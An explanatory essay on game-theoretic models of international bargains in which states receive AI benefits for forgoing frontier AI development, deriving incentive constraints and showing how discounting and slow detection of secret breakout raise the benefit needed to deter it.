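# Benefits as a deterrent to breaking AI restraint: the game-theoretic models

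## What is exchanged in a bargain of benefits for AI restraint?

In a benefits-for-restraint bargain, one state forgoes a technology that other states consider dangerous, and those states give it money, goods or access for as long as it does so. Governments have tried versions of this with nuclear technology since the 1950s. Some researchers now propose it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that access to AI's benefits could depend on joining international safety agreements. The hope is that a state receiving steady benefits for its restraint will not risk losing them. Game theory can help check when that hope is reasonable, though most of the models were developed for other subjects.

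### An imagined case

Suppose a middle-sized country has good universities, a national AI laboratory and the money for a large data centre, and is a few years from the frontier of AI. A coalition of states that host the leading AI companies would prefer that it never got there, and the two sides sign an agreement. The coalition is the provider and the country is the recipient.

The recipient promises not to train any model with more than an agreed amount of computation, to declare its large data centres and to admit inspectors. It may still use AI wherever it likes, adapt existing models and do research below the limit. In return, the provider supplies its best models to the recipient's hospitals and firms, and gives the recipient a quota of computing time and a yearly payment. These make up the benefit stream, assumed here to be worth 10 units a year.

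The unit is arbitrary, but zero stands for the recipient's position if it held back and got nothing in return, so the 10 counts only what the bargain adds. If hospitals could have bought the same models on the open market, free access saves them only the subscription price. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis list this redundancy among the main problems with benefit sharing. They note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of access to advanced models is falling fast. A provider may therefore spend a lot on benefits that add very little to what the recipient could already get on the market.

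Breakout means abandoning restraint to gain the forbidden capability. The recipient might renounce the agreement and openly start a large training run, or it might start one in an undeclared data centre and keep drawing benefits until somebody notices. The detection delay is the time between the start of the secret run and its discovery. Small breaches, such as a late report or a quarrel over an inspector's visa, are not breakout, although they cause problems too.

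Suppose the breakout gain is 50. This is the value, at the moment of breakout, of the new capability's military and commercial advantages, minus the cost of chips and electricity and an allowance for failure. Once the provider discovers the breach, it ends the benefit stream (revocation), and the recipient then receives a post-breakout payoff of 2 a year, perhaps from a rival supplier. These numbers are invented to make the argument calculable. Nobody has a good measurement of what breakout to frontier AI would be worth to a state.

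The recipient could also be a great power. Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. They consider sharing benefits conditionally with a competitor to assure it that its basic economic and security interests will survive another state's lead, but they expect such a programme to face greater political and security difficulties. A large rival would presumably gain more from breakout than the middle-sized country would, and miss the benefits less.

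### Which benefits can the provider switch off?

Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" broadly, and much of the interest in it is unrelated to restraint. Some advocates want faster growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to build their own AI industries. Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits by their place in the AI industry.

The first form of benefit is development resources, meaning computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. A provider could open a shared pool of computing power, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing. The second form is access to finished systems, which can come through ordinary applications, an API (which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines) or open-source models that anyone may download. The third form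 is a portion of company profits or tax revenue, which the recipient might receive as cash, as shares in AI companies or through a global fund.

How well a benefit works as a deterrent depends mainly on whether the provider can stop supplying it. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed. Each of their three categories includes some benefits that a provider can stop and some that it can't.

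| Form | What flows | Can the provider stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Cloud computing | Yes, at once |
| Resources | Chips shipped to the recipient | Only future shipments, repairs and software updates |
| Resources | Training for engineers, data, know-how | Only future courses and releases |
| Model access | Models on the provider's own machines | Yes, at once |
| Model access | Downloadable models | No, apart from later versions |
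| Financial proceeds | Yearly payments | Future instalments only |
| Financial proceeds | Shares in AI companies | Only by freezing the shares or withholding dividends |

Legal controls can extend a little further than the physical switch. Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new US authorisation if the operator starts renting large amounts of capacity to companies headquartered in China (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule gives the US some control over chips that have already left the country. That control works on an operator that fears American penalties, but it would do much less against a government that had decided to break the restraint agreement and had the chips on its own soil.

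Recipients have reason to dislike the provider's ability to cut off benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege, and that a sudden withdrawal might leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. They also list coercion among the general hazards of benefit sharing. A provider that can punish a breach by withdrawing benefits could also threaten to withdraw them to extort concessions from a recipient that had done nothing wrong, so a recipient will want some assurance about when the provider may use this power. Clare and colleagues add that financial proceeds give recipients the most flexibility, while shared resources do the most for a country's own AI capability, which worries people who fear the spread of dangerous systems.

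### The nuclear precedent

Proposals to trade benefits for AI restraint usually take a nuclear bargain as their model. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to spread civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Dennis and colleagues, drawing on a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, imagine an AI counterpart in which an alliance of countries commits to safe development and keeps high-risk models from non-members. They say such "grand bargains" have succeeded in other domains. How far this is true of the nuclear bargain depends on what its terms were.

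The main text of the nuclear bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy if it respects the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring weapons. It also commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. Members able to help others develop peaceful uses must do so, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with regard to the needs of developing regions. In Article VI, members commit to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

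Many non-nuclear governments read these clauses as an exchange in which they gave up the bomb and the nuclear powers owe them technology and disarmament in return. Others read the treaty as a security agreement from the start. On this reading, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear states, most other members wanted neighbours without bombs, and Article IV mainly reassured those members that the ban did not cover civilian reactors. The wording partly supports both readings. Article IV calls peaceful use an "inalienable right" that the treaty does not affect, which suggests that the right was not granted in exchange for giving up weapons. But the treaty also includes a duty to help, which a plain ban on weapons would not need.

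If the security reading is closer to the truth, the treaty's long membership list is poor evidence that benefits deter breakout, because most members would have abstained anyway. Even on the other reading, Article IV is a loose sort of benefit stream. It names no quantities and no dates, so a member cannot easily work out what it would forfeit by leaving. (Whether civilian help brought some recipients closer to a bomb is a separate dispute.)

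### Where AI agreements stood in December 2026

As far as public reporting to early December 2026 shows, no state has agreed to forgo frontier AI in return for benefits. Governments have made promises about AI safety and offered AI benefits abroad, but they have not linked the two.

The most concrete promises come from companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House, and on 3 December the two sides set deadlines for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines as the end of that month for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The news outlet Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as nonbinding. In any case, its parties are one government and firms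 it can already regulate, and the firms remain free to keep developing frontier models.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in near-identical statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports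 that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement limits how the two countries use AI but does not restrict what they build.

Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to trade, but it is mostly withholding them. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Bessent told the same interviewers that orders were few because China was trying to build its own chips. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, licensed H200s would make a weak benefit stream, since China is already learning to do without them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the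 September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

Other governments have gone no further. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, which VOA says covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 US partnership that pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, and a Chinese initiative with "shared benefits" among its three principles. Both look like attempts to win friends, and their report mentions no promise by the recipients to stay below a limit.

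Restraint on the scale of the imagined case exists only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper acknowledges drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and the risk that verification leaks secrets.

Plan A is a more recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the group recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan fundamentally an arms control deal, in which joint regulation frees each country from the fear that the other is racing ahead. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the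 ending*, the deal would start with the two powers and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. The group estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and concludes that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

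If Plan A failed, the computing power built since the deal would be destroyed. Each side would hold kill switches over the other's new data centres, or the centres would be in third countries, where an attack need not start a war. Destroying the centres would remove the reward for restraint and also reduce what a defector could gain, because it needs them for the breakout. Ending a benefit stream removes only the reward and leaves the recipient's own laboratory running.

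### The ideas behind the models

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for the total value one side places on an outcome. The recipient's payoff of 10 a year includes money, better hospitals and whatever prestige the agreement brings. A breakout gain of 50 means that the government values breakout as much as five years of benefits received at once. The finance ministry may want the benefits while the generals want the capability, and a single payoff for the whole government leaves out that disagreement.

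The 50 comes immediately and the 10s come year by year, so comparing them requires a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit due next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's 10 is worth 9 now, the following year's is worth 8.1, and a payment ten years away is worth about 3.5. A state's continuation value is the present value of everything it expects from keeping the bargain. Impatience and doubt about whether the agreement will last both lower the discount factor. A perfectly patient government would also have a discount factor of 0.9 if it saw a one-in-ten chance each year that the agreement would collapse and leave it with nothing.

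The two sides face the same choices every year, so this is a repeated game. If there were only one year, the recipient would take the payment and break out, and a provider that expected this would not pay. Repetition helps because how each side acts this year can affect how the other treats it next year.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each side, such that neither side gains by changing only its own plan. Suppose the provider plans to supply benefits until the first breach and never again after it, and the recipient plans to hold back as long as the benefits arrive. These plans can form an equilibrium if the provider values restraint enough and the stream of benefits is worth enough to the recipient (the exact test for the recipient is its incentive constraint). But never supplying benefits and breaking out also form an equilibrium. A proof that the cooperative equilibrium exists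 therefore shows that a bargain could hold, but not that two suspicious governments would reach one.

The provider's threat to revoke the benefits is credible only if the provider would want to carry it out. Suppose the recipient has broken out, and revocation would now lose the provider's companies a large customer and drive the recipient towards a rival. The provider might well keep supplying, and a recipient that expects this has little to fear. Game theorists rule out such bluffs by requiring each plan to be the best available at every point in the game, even at points that should never arise. They call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The provider's promise to keep supplying a recipient that complies must meet the same requirement, because a recipient that expects to be cut off whatever it does gains nothing from good behaviour.

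Unlike two firms in the same country, states mostly cannot rely on a court to enforce a bargain. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it relies on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, to enforce its judgments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A bargain over frontier AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that every year the recipient must prefer to keep holding back and the provider must prefer to keep providing the benefits.

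## When is a stream of benefits worth more than breaking out?

Whether a recipient prefers to keep the bargain depends on the yearly benefit, the breakout gain, what it would receive each year after a breakout, and how heavily it discounts the future. The incentive constraint combines these in a single inequality.

The simplest version assumes that the provider notices a breakout at once and stops the benefits. In practice, detection takes time and money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between rival powers, with secret advances and costly monitoring. In that model, cooperation can hold if each country gains at least enough from it to cover the cost of monitoring closely enough to deter a secret advance. A bargain is easiest when detection is instant and free, so benefits too small to deter a breakout in that case will also be too small when detection is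 slow.

### Deriving the incentive constraint

Call the yearly benefit b and the discount factor δ. The recipient values this year's benefit at b, next year's at δb, the following year's at δ²b, and so on. Its continuation value V is the sum of these:

V = b + δb + δ²b + …

Multiplying every term by δ gives δV = δb + δ²b + …, which is the same list without the first b. Subtracting one from the other leaves V − δV = b, and therefore

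V = b/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream is worth ten times the yearly benefit, so a recipient that gets 10 a year values the bargain at 100.

If the recipient breaks out, it collects the breakout gain K immediately and receives the post-breakout payoff v in that year and every later one. Breakout is therefore worth K + v/(1 − δ). In the running example this comes to 50 + 20 = 70, so the recipient keeps the bargain. In general, complying pays at least as well as breaking out if

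b/(1 − δ) ≥ K + v/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives the incentive constraint:

b ≥ v + (1 − δ)K

To deter a breakout, the benefit each year must at least equal what the recipient would get each year after breaking out, plus a premium of (1 − δ)K, where K is the gain from breaking out and δ is the discount factor. The premium is the yearly income that the recipient values as much as K. With a discount factor of 0.9, a government values 5 a year forever as much as 50 now. If K is 50 and the government would get 2 a year after a breakout, the smallest benefit that deters it is 2 + 5 = 7 a year.

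The same inequality can be written as (b − v)/(1 − δ) ≥ K. The left side is the provider's leverage, the present value of what it can take away. At a benefit of 10, leverage is 8/0.1 = 80, which exceeds the breakout gain of 50.

The recipient could also comply for a few years and break out later. In this version of the model, it faces the same choice every year, so a recipient that prefers to comply this year will prefer to comply next year too. That would change if the gain from breaking out grew over time.

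The breakout gain stays at 50 even though the provider detects the breach instantly, because a country that has trained a forbidden AI system still has it after the benefits stop. A lot of cheating between states works differently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models a cheater that profits only until the other side notices and responds, and he points out that instant detection and response would remove the temptation. For example, a country that imposes a forbidden tariff loses most of its advantage once its partners retaliate.

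Apart from that difference, the constraint is a standard result in new notation. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith derive it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better in any single round by cheating, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Cooperation can last if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P is the payoff from mutual cheating. In the running example, the recipient gets T = 52 in the year it breaks out, R = 10 in a year of compliance and P = 2 in a year after the cut-off, so δ must be at least 0.84.

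### What lowers a government's discount factor?

Holding the breakout gain at 50 and the post-breakout payoff at 2, the discount factor has a large effect on the price of restraint.

| Discount factor | Smallest benefit that deters breakout | Leverage at a benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 80 |
| 0.84 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 16 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.7 values 50 now as much as 15 a year forever, so it needs 17 a year to hold back. If it receives only 10 a year, which was more than enough for the more patient government, it is much better off breaking out.

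A government in a debt crisis or a war can become impatient because it badly needs resources this year. A leader who expects to lose office soon may count only the benefits that arrive before then. This shorter horizon lowers the discount factor, as do impatience and doubt about the bargain.

The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's and sees a 5% chance each year that the bargain will end. Its discount factor is about 0.9. If its leader cares only about benefits received in office and has a 20% chance of losing office each year, the leader's discount factor is about 0.72, and the benefit needed to deter breakout rises from 7 to about 16.

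Doubt about the bargain only has this effect if the recipient could lose its chance to break out by waiting. If the agreement might collapse for outside reasons, but the recipient could still break out afterwards for the same 50, it has no reason to hurry. It can take the benefits while they last and break out later. But if the collapse would also end that chance, perhaps because the provider had cut off the supply of chips, the recipient has a reason to break out first.

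Some doubt is unavoidable, because permanent limits would forgo the technology's benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that, for this reason, most proposals to limit AI development envisage an eventual end to the agreement. (A final year that everyone knows in advance creates a further problem.)

The table also assumes that the whole breakout gain arrives at once, but frontier AI might cost a lot at first and pay back slowly. Suppose breakout costs 30 immediately and then brings an extra 8 a year for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the net gain is 80 − 30 = 50, and the recipient needs 7 a year, as before. At 0.95, the net gain is 130 and the recipient needs 8.5 a year. At 0.7, the project loses money and a benefit of 1 a year is enough. In this case, patience makes breakout more tempting. The benefit needed to deter a real government therefore depends heavily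 on whether breakout would bring a quick gain or a lasting advantage.

Studies of war describe a similar reversal. *The Dark Side of the Future* quotes the observation that the more a declining state values the future, the more incentive it has to fight now, even though patience helps sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A recipient that expects restraint to leave it permanently behind could reason the same way.

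Patience can also delay the agreement. In Fearon's model, two states first each hold out for the deal they prefer, then have to enforce whichever deal they choose. If there is any delay, its expected length is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so halving the rate doubles the expected wait. Patient states hold out because the better deal will benefit them for a long time and they lose little by waiting. A recipient that can be trusted with a benefit of 8 may therefore spend years demanding 12.

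There is little AI-specific evidence on patience. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A slower pace is more likely in equilibrium when the firms are more patient (have a lower discount rate), when safety research progresses faster, and when the technology is more dangerous. This result supports the usual view of patience but doesn't test this bargain, because the firms restrain themselves and no provider pays a recipient.

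### The threat of a permanent cut-off

The derivation assumed that the provider would permanently stop the benefits after one breach, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. McGillivray and Smith describe it as the limiting case for the prisoner's dilemma, because if the permanent loss of cooperation cannot deter two unified states from cheating, no milder threat will.

A temporary suspension would have to be long to deter a breakout. In the running example, a recipient that breaks out loses 8 for every year without benefits. The present value of the loss from a nine-year suspension would be about 49, slightly less than the gain from breaking out. A ten-year suspension would raise the loss to about 52, which is just enough. Few governments could credibly promise what their successors will do in ten years.

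An advantage of permanent cut-off over more elaborate threats is that both sides may want to carry it out. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes an earlier result by James Friedman in which players respond to a breach by permanently returning to behaviour that would be an equilibrium if they met only once. Here that means no benefits and no restraint, and neither side gains by departing from this alone. The threat is therefore credible, provided that supplying the benefits was not profitable for the provider in itself.

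Fudenberg and Maskin study the folk theorem for repeated games. They define a player's minimum payoff as the lowest that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In a two-player game, they show that any achievable pair of payoffs that gives both players more than this minimum can be an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient enough. In their proof, a player who cheats faces punishment long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a player who fails to carry out the punishment is punished in the same way.

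In the bargain, even a small benefit can therefore deter a sufficiently patient recipient. If the breakout gain is fixed at 50 and the post-breakout payoff is 2, a benefit of 3 is enough once the discount factor reaches 0.98. The theorem provides no evidence that any actual government is that patient.

It also assumes the players face the same game in every round. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft about technology races, object that ordinary repeated games leave out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from one period to the next. A successful breakout permanently changes the recipient's position. The incentive constraint allows for this only by putting all the consequences into K and v, which is convenient but hides how they would unfold.

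The economist Dilip Abreu asked how much cooperation players can sustain when they are not extremely patient. In his 1986 work on collusion between firms, quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), he argued that how severely firms can credibly threaten to punish cheating limits how far they can collude. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalised the idea. Each player has a worst equilibrium, the one that gives that player the lowest payoff. If any credible threat can sustain a behaviour, then threatening each player with its own worst equilibrium, whatever the breach, can sustain it too. If a player tries to escape the punishment, the others start it again.

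A provider can therefore substitute harsher punishment for larger benefits. If it could add sanctions to the cut-off and hold the recipient to −3 a year instead of 2, the smallest benefit that deters breakout would fall from 7 to 2. But sanctions hurt the provider too, so the threat is credible only if the provider would rather accept that harm than leave a breakout unsanctioned. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, punishers carry out the punishment because they fear being punished themselves if they don't, but it is hard to see who would punish a coalition of the leading AI states for being too lenient.

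Abreu's result does not justify answering every breach with a permanent cut-off. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2015) gives examples in which players move one after another within a round and the punishment has to depend on the type of breach. A provider that ships chips after each inspection is playing this kind of game. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, also notes that permanent punishment is too harsh for very patient players who see only noisy signals, because a misleading signal will eventually end their cooperation.

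### A job worth keeping

Employers face a similar problem with workers they cannot watch all the time. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start with a labour market in which anyone who loses a job can immediately find another at the same wage. Workers then lose nothing by being fired, so they shirk. A firm can respond by paying more than the going rate, so that its workers would earn less if they were fired. When every firm does this, firms hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes the threat of dismissal effective. Economists call a wage raised for such reasons an efficiency wage.

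Shapiro and Stiglitz derive a "no-shirking condition" for the wage, which matches the recipient's incentive constraint closely. Let w be the wage, e the cost of effort per unit of time, r the interest rate, U the value of being unemployed, s the rate at which jobs end for unrelated reasons and q the rate at which firms catch shirkers. A little rearrangement turns their condition into

w − e ≥ rU + (r + s)(e/q)

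| Worker | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Wage minus the cost of effort, w − e | Benefit, b |
| Income equivalent of being unemployed, rU | Post-breakout payoff, v |
| Interest rate plus the rate at which jobs end anyway, r + s | One minus the discount factor, 1 − δ |
| Average effort saved before the firm catches a shirker, e/q | Breakout gain, K |

The wage needed to deter shirking is higher if workers are impatient, if they expect to leave soon, if firms seldom catch shirkers, or if unemployment benefits are generous. A rival supplier that supports a recipient after a breach has the same effect as generous unemployment benefits.

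The comparison also explains why the recipient must do better inside the bargain than outside it. Suppose the provider offered 2.5 a year, slightly more than the recipient could get elsewhere. The recipient would sign, because it could still break out later. But the offer is worth only 25 to it and breakout is worth 70, so it would not stay restrained for long. Deterrence depends on the extra 5 a year in the minimum benefit of 7, though the provider's taxpayers may see it as overpayment.

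The comparison with shirking workers is imperfect because a shirker gains only a little leisure before the firm finds out, while a state that breaks out keeps its new capability. Firms' wage policies also create the unemployment that makes dismissal painful, but a benefits bargain doesn't automatically create hardship for a recipient that loses its provider.

### Would governments follow the arithmetic?

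When the incentive constraint is satisfied, restraint is possible in equilibrium, but mutual distrust remains an equilibrium. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much this matters. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round of a repeated game, a random draw decided whether the same pair would play another, and the chance of continuing served as the discount factor.

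Raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 had little effect on beginners. For one standard set of payoffs, the pooled data imply that first-round cooperation would rise from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when the payoffs could not support it in equilibrium. So the constraint does seem to separate hopeless bargains from possible ones. But governments negotiating over frontier AI would be closer to the beginners, because they would have had no practice games.

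In the experiments, cooperation rates were high only where cooperating remained attractive to players who were quite unsure what their partner would do. The same idea can be applied to the running example if the recipient thinks the provider may never deliver any benefits. The recipient can hold back for a year to find out. If no benefits arrive, it can break out then, which is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 today. With a promised benefit of 10, holding back is worthwhile if the recipient sees at least a 19% chance that the provider is sincere. With a promised benefit of 7.5, that chance must be at least 58%, and at the minimum of 7 the recipient must be certain. A benefit well above the minimum therefore also makes up for some distrust.

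Negotiation can also help, because the parties to a treaty at least tell each other which equilibrium they intend to play. Fearon stresses that there are usually many self-enforcing deals and that states must bargain over which to adopt. He adds that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable. If so, a good record of compliance with existing treaties is weaker evidence about harder cases than it seems, because many of those cases never led to a signed treaty.

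A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the payoffs. Fearon complains that scholars who apply simple games to international politics spend most of their effort arguing about what the right payoffs are. One answer is to compare possible agreements without measuring each one exactly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of AI agreements in which a defector restarts the race. The most stable agreement in this model is the one that would least increase the first defector's chance of winning. An analyst may be able to rank agreements this way without knowing what winning is worth.

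The constraint can also show how wrong an estimate of the breakout gain would have to be before the bargain failed. With leverage of 80, the provider does not need to know whether the gain is 40 or 60. But if the gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 120, a benefit of 10 has a 40% chance of being too small, even though the average gain of 70 is below the provider's leverage. A benefit of 13 raises the chance of deterrence to 90%. For frontier AI, even that range may be too narrow, and deterrence depends on the recipient's own estimate, which it has good reason to exaggerate in negotiations.

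Finally, assigning a single payoff to the whole government ignores its internal disagreements. If a few generals and officials decide whether to break out, the relevant b is what the benefits are worth to them, which may be much less than what the country receives. A provider can respond by choosing benefits that matter to those people or by directing its threat at them.

In McGillivray and Smith's model, foreign partners refuse to deal with a leader who has cheated but resume cooperation with a successor. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader if they would lose more from going without cooperation than from removing the leader. A leader whom citizens can easily remove therefore risks losing office as well as the country's benefits. With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, cooperation under an ordinary grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. If holding office is worth 4 a period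 to the leader, the threat of removal lowers this to 0.2.

They offer Jordan as an example. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to the new king, although few of Jordan's policies seemed likely to change.

The method suits policy disputes better than breakout. If benefits resumed as soon as a new leader took office, a country that broke out would only have to replace its leader to have both the forbidden capability and the benefits. The provider would have to insist that the new government destroy what the old one had built, and could do little about what the country's engineers had learned.

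## How do slow and uncertain detection change the result?

In the running example, a benefit of 10 a year easily deters a recipient that would lose it as soon as it started to break out. But a recipient that can work on the forbidden capability in secret, and keep the benefit for another five years, does better by breaking out.

Slow detection also gives the recipient time to finish developing the capability. Once it has, other states may be unable to stop the project or catch up, whatever they do about the benefits. A provider can offer a larger benefit to make up for the years of payments the recipient collects while cheating, but that does not give other states more time to respond.

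### Benefits that continue after a breakout

The detection delay, L, is the number of years that benefits continue after a breakout begins. If the provider's intelligence services took two years to find an undeclared data centre, and the members of the coalition took another year to agree on what the evidence showed and stop the supply, L would be three years.

Suppose the recipient breaks out now and the provider stops the benefits L years later. The recipient collects the breakout gain K at once and loses nothing for L years. After that it loses b − v every year, the difference between the benefit and the post-breakout payoff. Those losses are worth (b − v)/(1 − δ) when they begin, but only δ^L times as much at the moment of breakout. Complying therefore pays at least as well if

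δ^L(b − v)/(1 − δ) ≥ K

which gives a new incentive constraint:

b ≥ v + (1 − δ)K/δ^L

With no delay, this is the same as the earlier constraint. Each year of delay divides the premium (1 − δ)K by δ, so the premium grows exponentially with the length of the delay. The table shows the smallest benefit that deters breakout when the breakout gain is still 50 and the post-breakout payoff is 2.

| Detection delay | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
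|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7 | 17 |
| 1 year | 4.6 | 7.6 | 23.4 |
| 2 years | 4.8 | 8.2 | 32.6 |
| 4 years | 5.1 | 9.6 | 64.5 |
| 8 years | 5.8 | 13.6 | 262 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 is still enough to deter breakout after a four-year delay in detection. The delay cuts the provider's leverage from 80 to about 52, just above the breakout gain of 50.

Delay raises the required benefit much more when a government is impatient. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 values a loss four years away at less than a quarter of the same loss today, so the provider would have to give it benefits worth 64.5 every year to prevent a single gain of 50, which no provider would agree to do. Cutting the delay from four years to one would lower the required benefit by 41 a year for this government, but by less than half a unit a year for a government with a discount factor of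 0.95. Faster detection is therefore most valuable against impatient governments, such as those in crisis or those whose leaders expect to lose office soon.

### When discovery is a matter of luck

Nobody knows in advance how long a secret project will stay secret. Suppose that at the end of each year the provider has a chance q of discovering it, however long the project has already run. Let A be the average value today of one unit that the recipient begins to lose when the provider discovers the project. After one year, either the discovery has happened or the recipient is back where it started, so

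A = δ[q + (1 − q)A]

Solving for A and putting it in place of δ^L gives

b ≥ v + (1 − δ)K × [1 + (1 − δ)/(δq)]

If q is 0.25, discovery takes four years on average and the recipient needs benefits of about 9.2 a year, compared with 9.6 when the delay is exactly four years. The uncertain delay deters slightly better because some discoveries come early, and early losses count for more than late ones. The difference is large for the impatient government, which needs about 43 a year instead of 64.5. So a provider gains something if the recipient cannot predict when the provider will discover a violation.

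At a 10% chance of discovery a year, the smallest benefit that deters breaking restraint rises to 12.6. A provider that offers 10 needs the chance of discovery to be at least 18.5% a year.

This calculation assumes that every breakout is eventually discovered. Suppose instead that the provider either discovers the breakout immediately, with probability p, or never discovers it. The premium is then (1 − δ)K/p. If p is 50%, the recipient needs 12 a year, and a benefit of 10 deters it only if p is at least 62.5%. In both cases, deterrence depends on how likely the recipient thinks it is to be caught. A provider with excellent spies may find it hard to prove how good they are without exposing them.

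Very patient players can still cooperate when information arrives late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves this for lags with an upper limit. Suppose each player learns within four years what the others did. The players can divide the game into five threads, one for years 0, 5, 10 and so on, another for years 1, 6, 11 and so on, and respond in each thread only to what happened in that thread. When a thread comes round again, everyone has seen what happened in it last time. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without a lag, but with a discount factor of δ⁵ instead of δ, which is 0.59 if δ is 0.9. Players with a high enough δ can then sustain whatever patient players could sustain without the lag. The paper extends the result, under further conditions, to lags of any length and to a small chance that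 some information never arrives.

Delay can still do harm when players are only moderately patient. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) confirms that very patient players can cooperate despite fixed delays, but it also gives an example where delay reduces the set of equilibria for a range of discount factors. In all of this work, the players also face the same game in every round, an assumption that Stafford and Trager object to.

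### How often must inspectors come?

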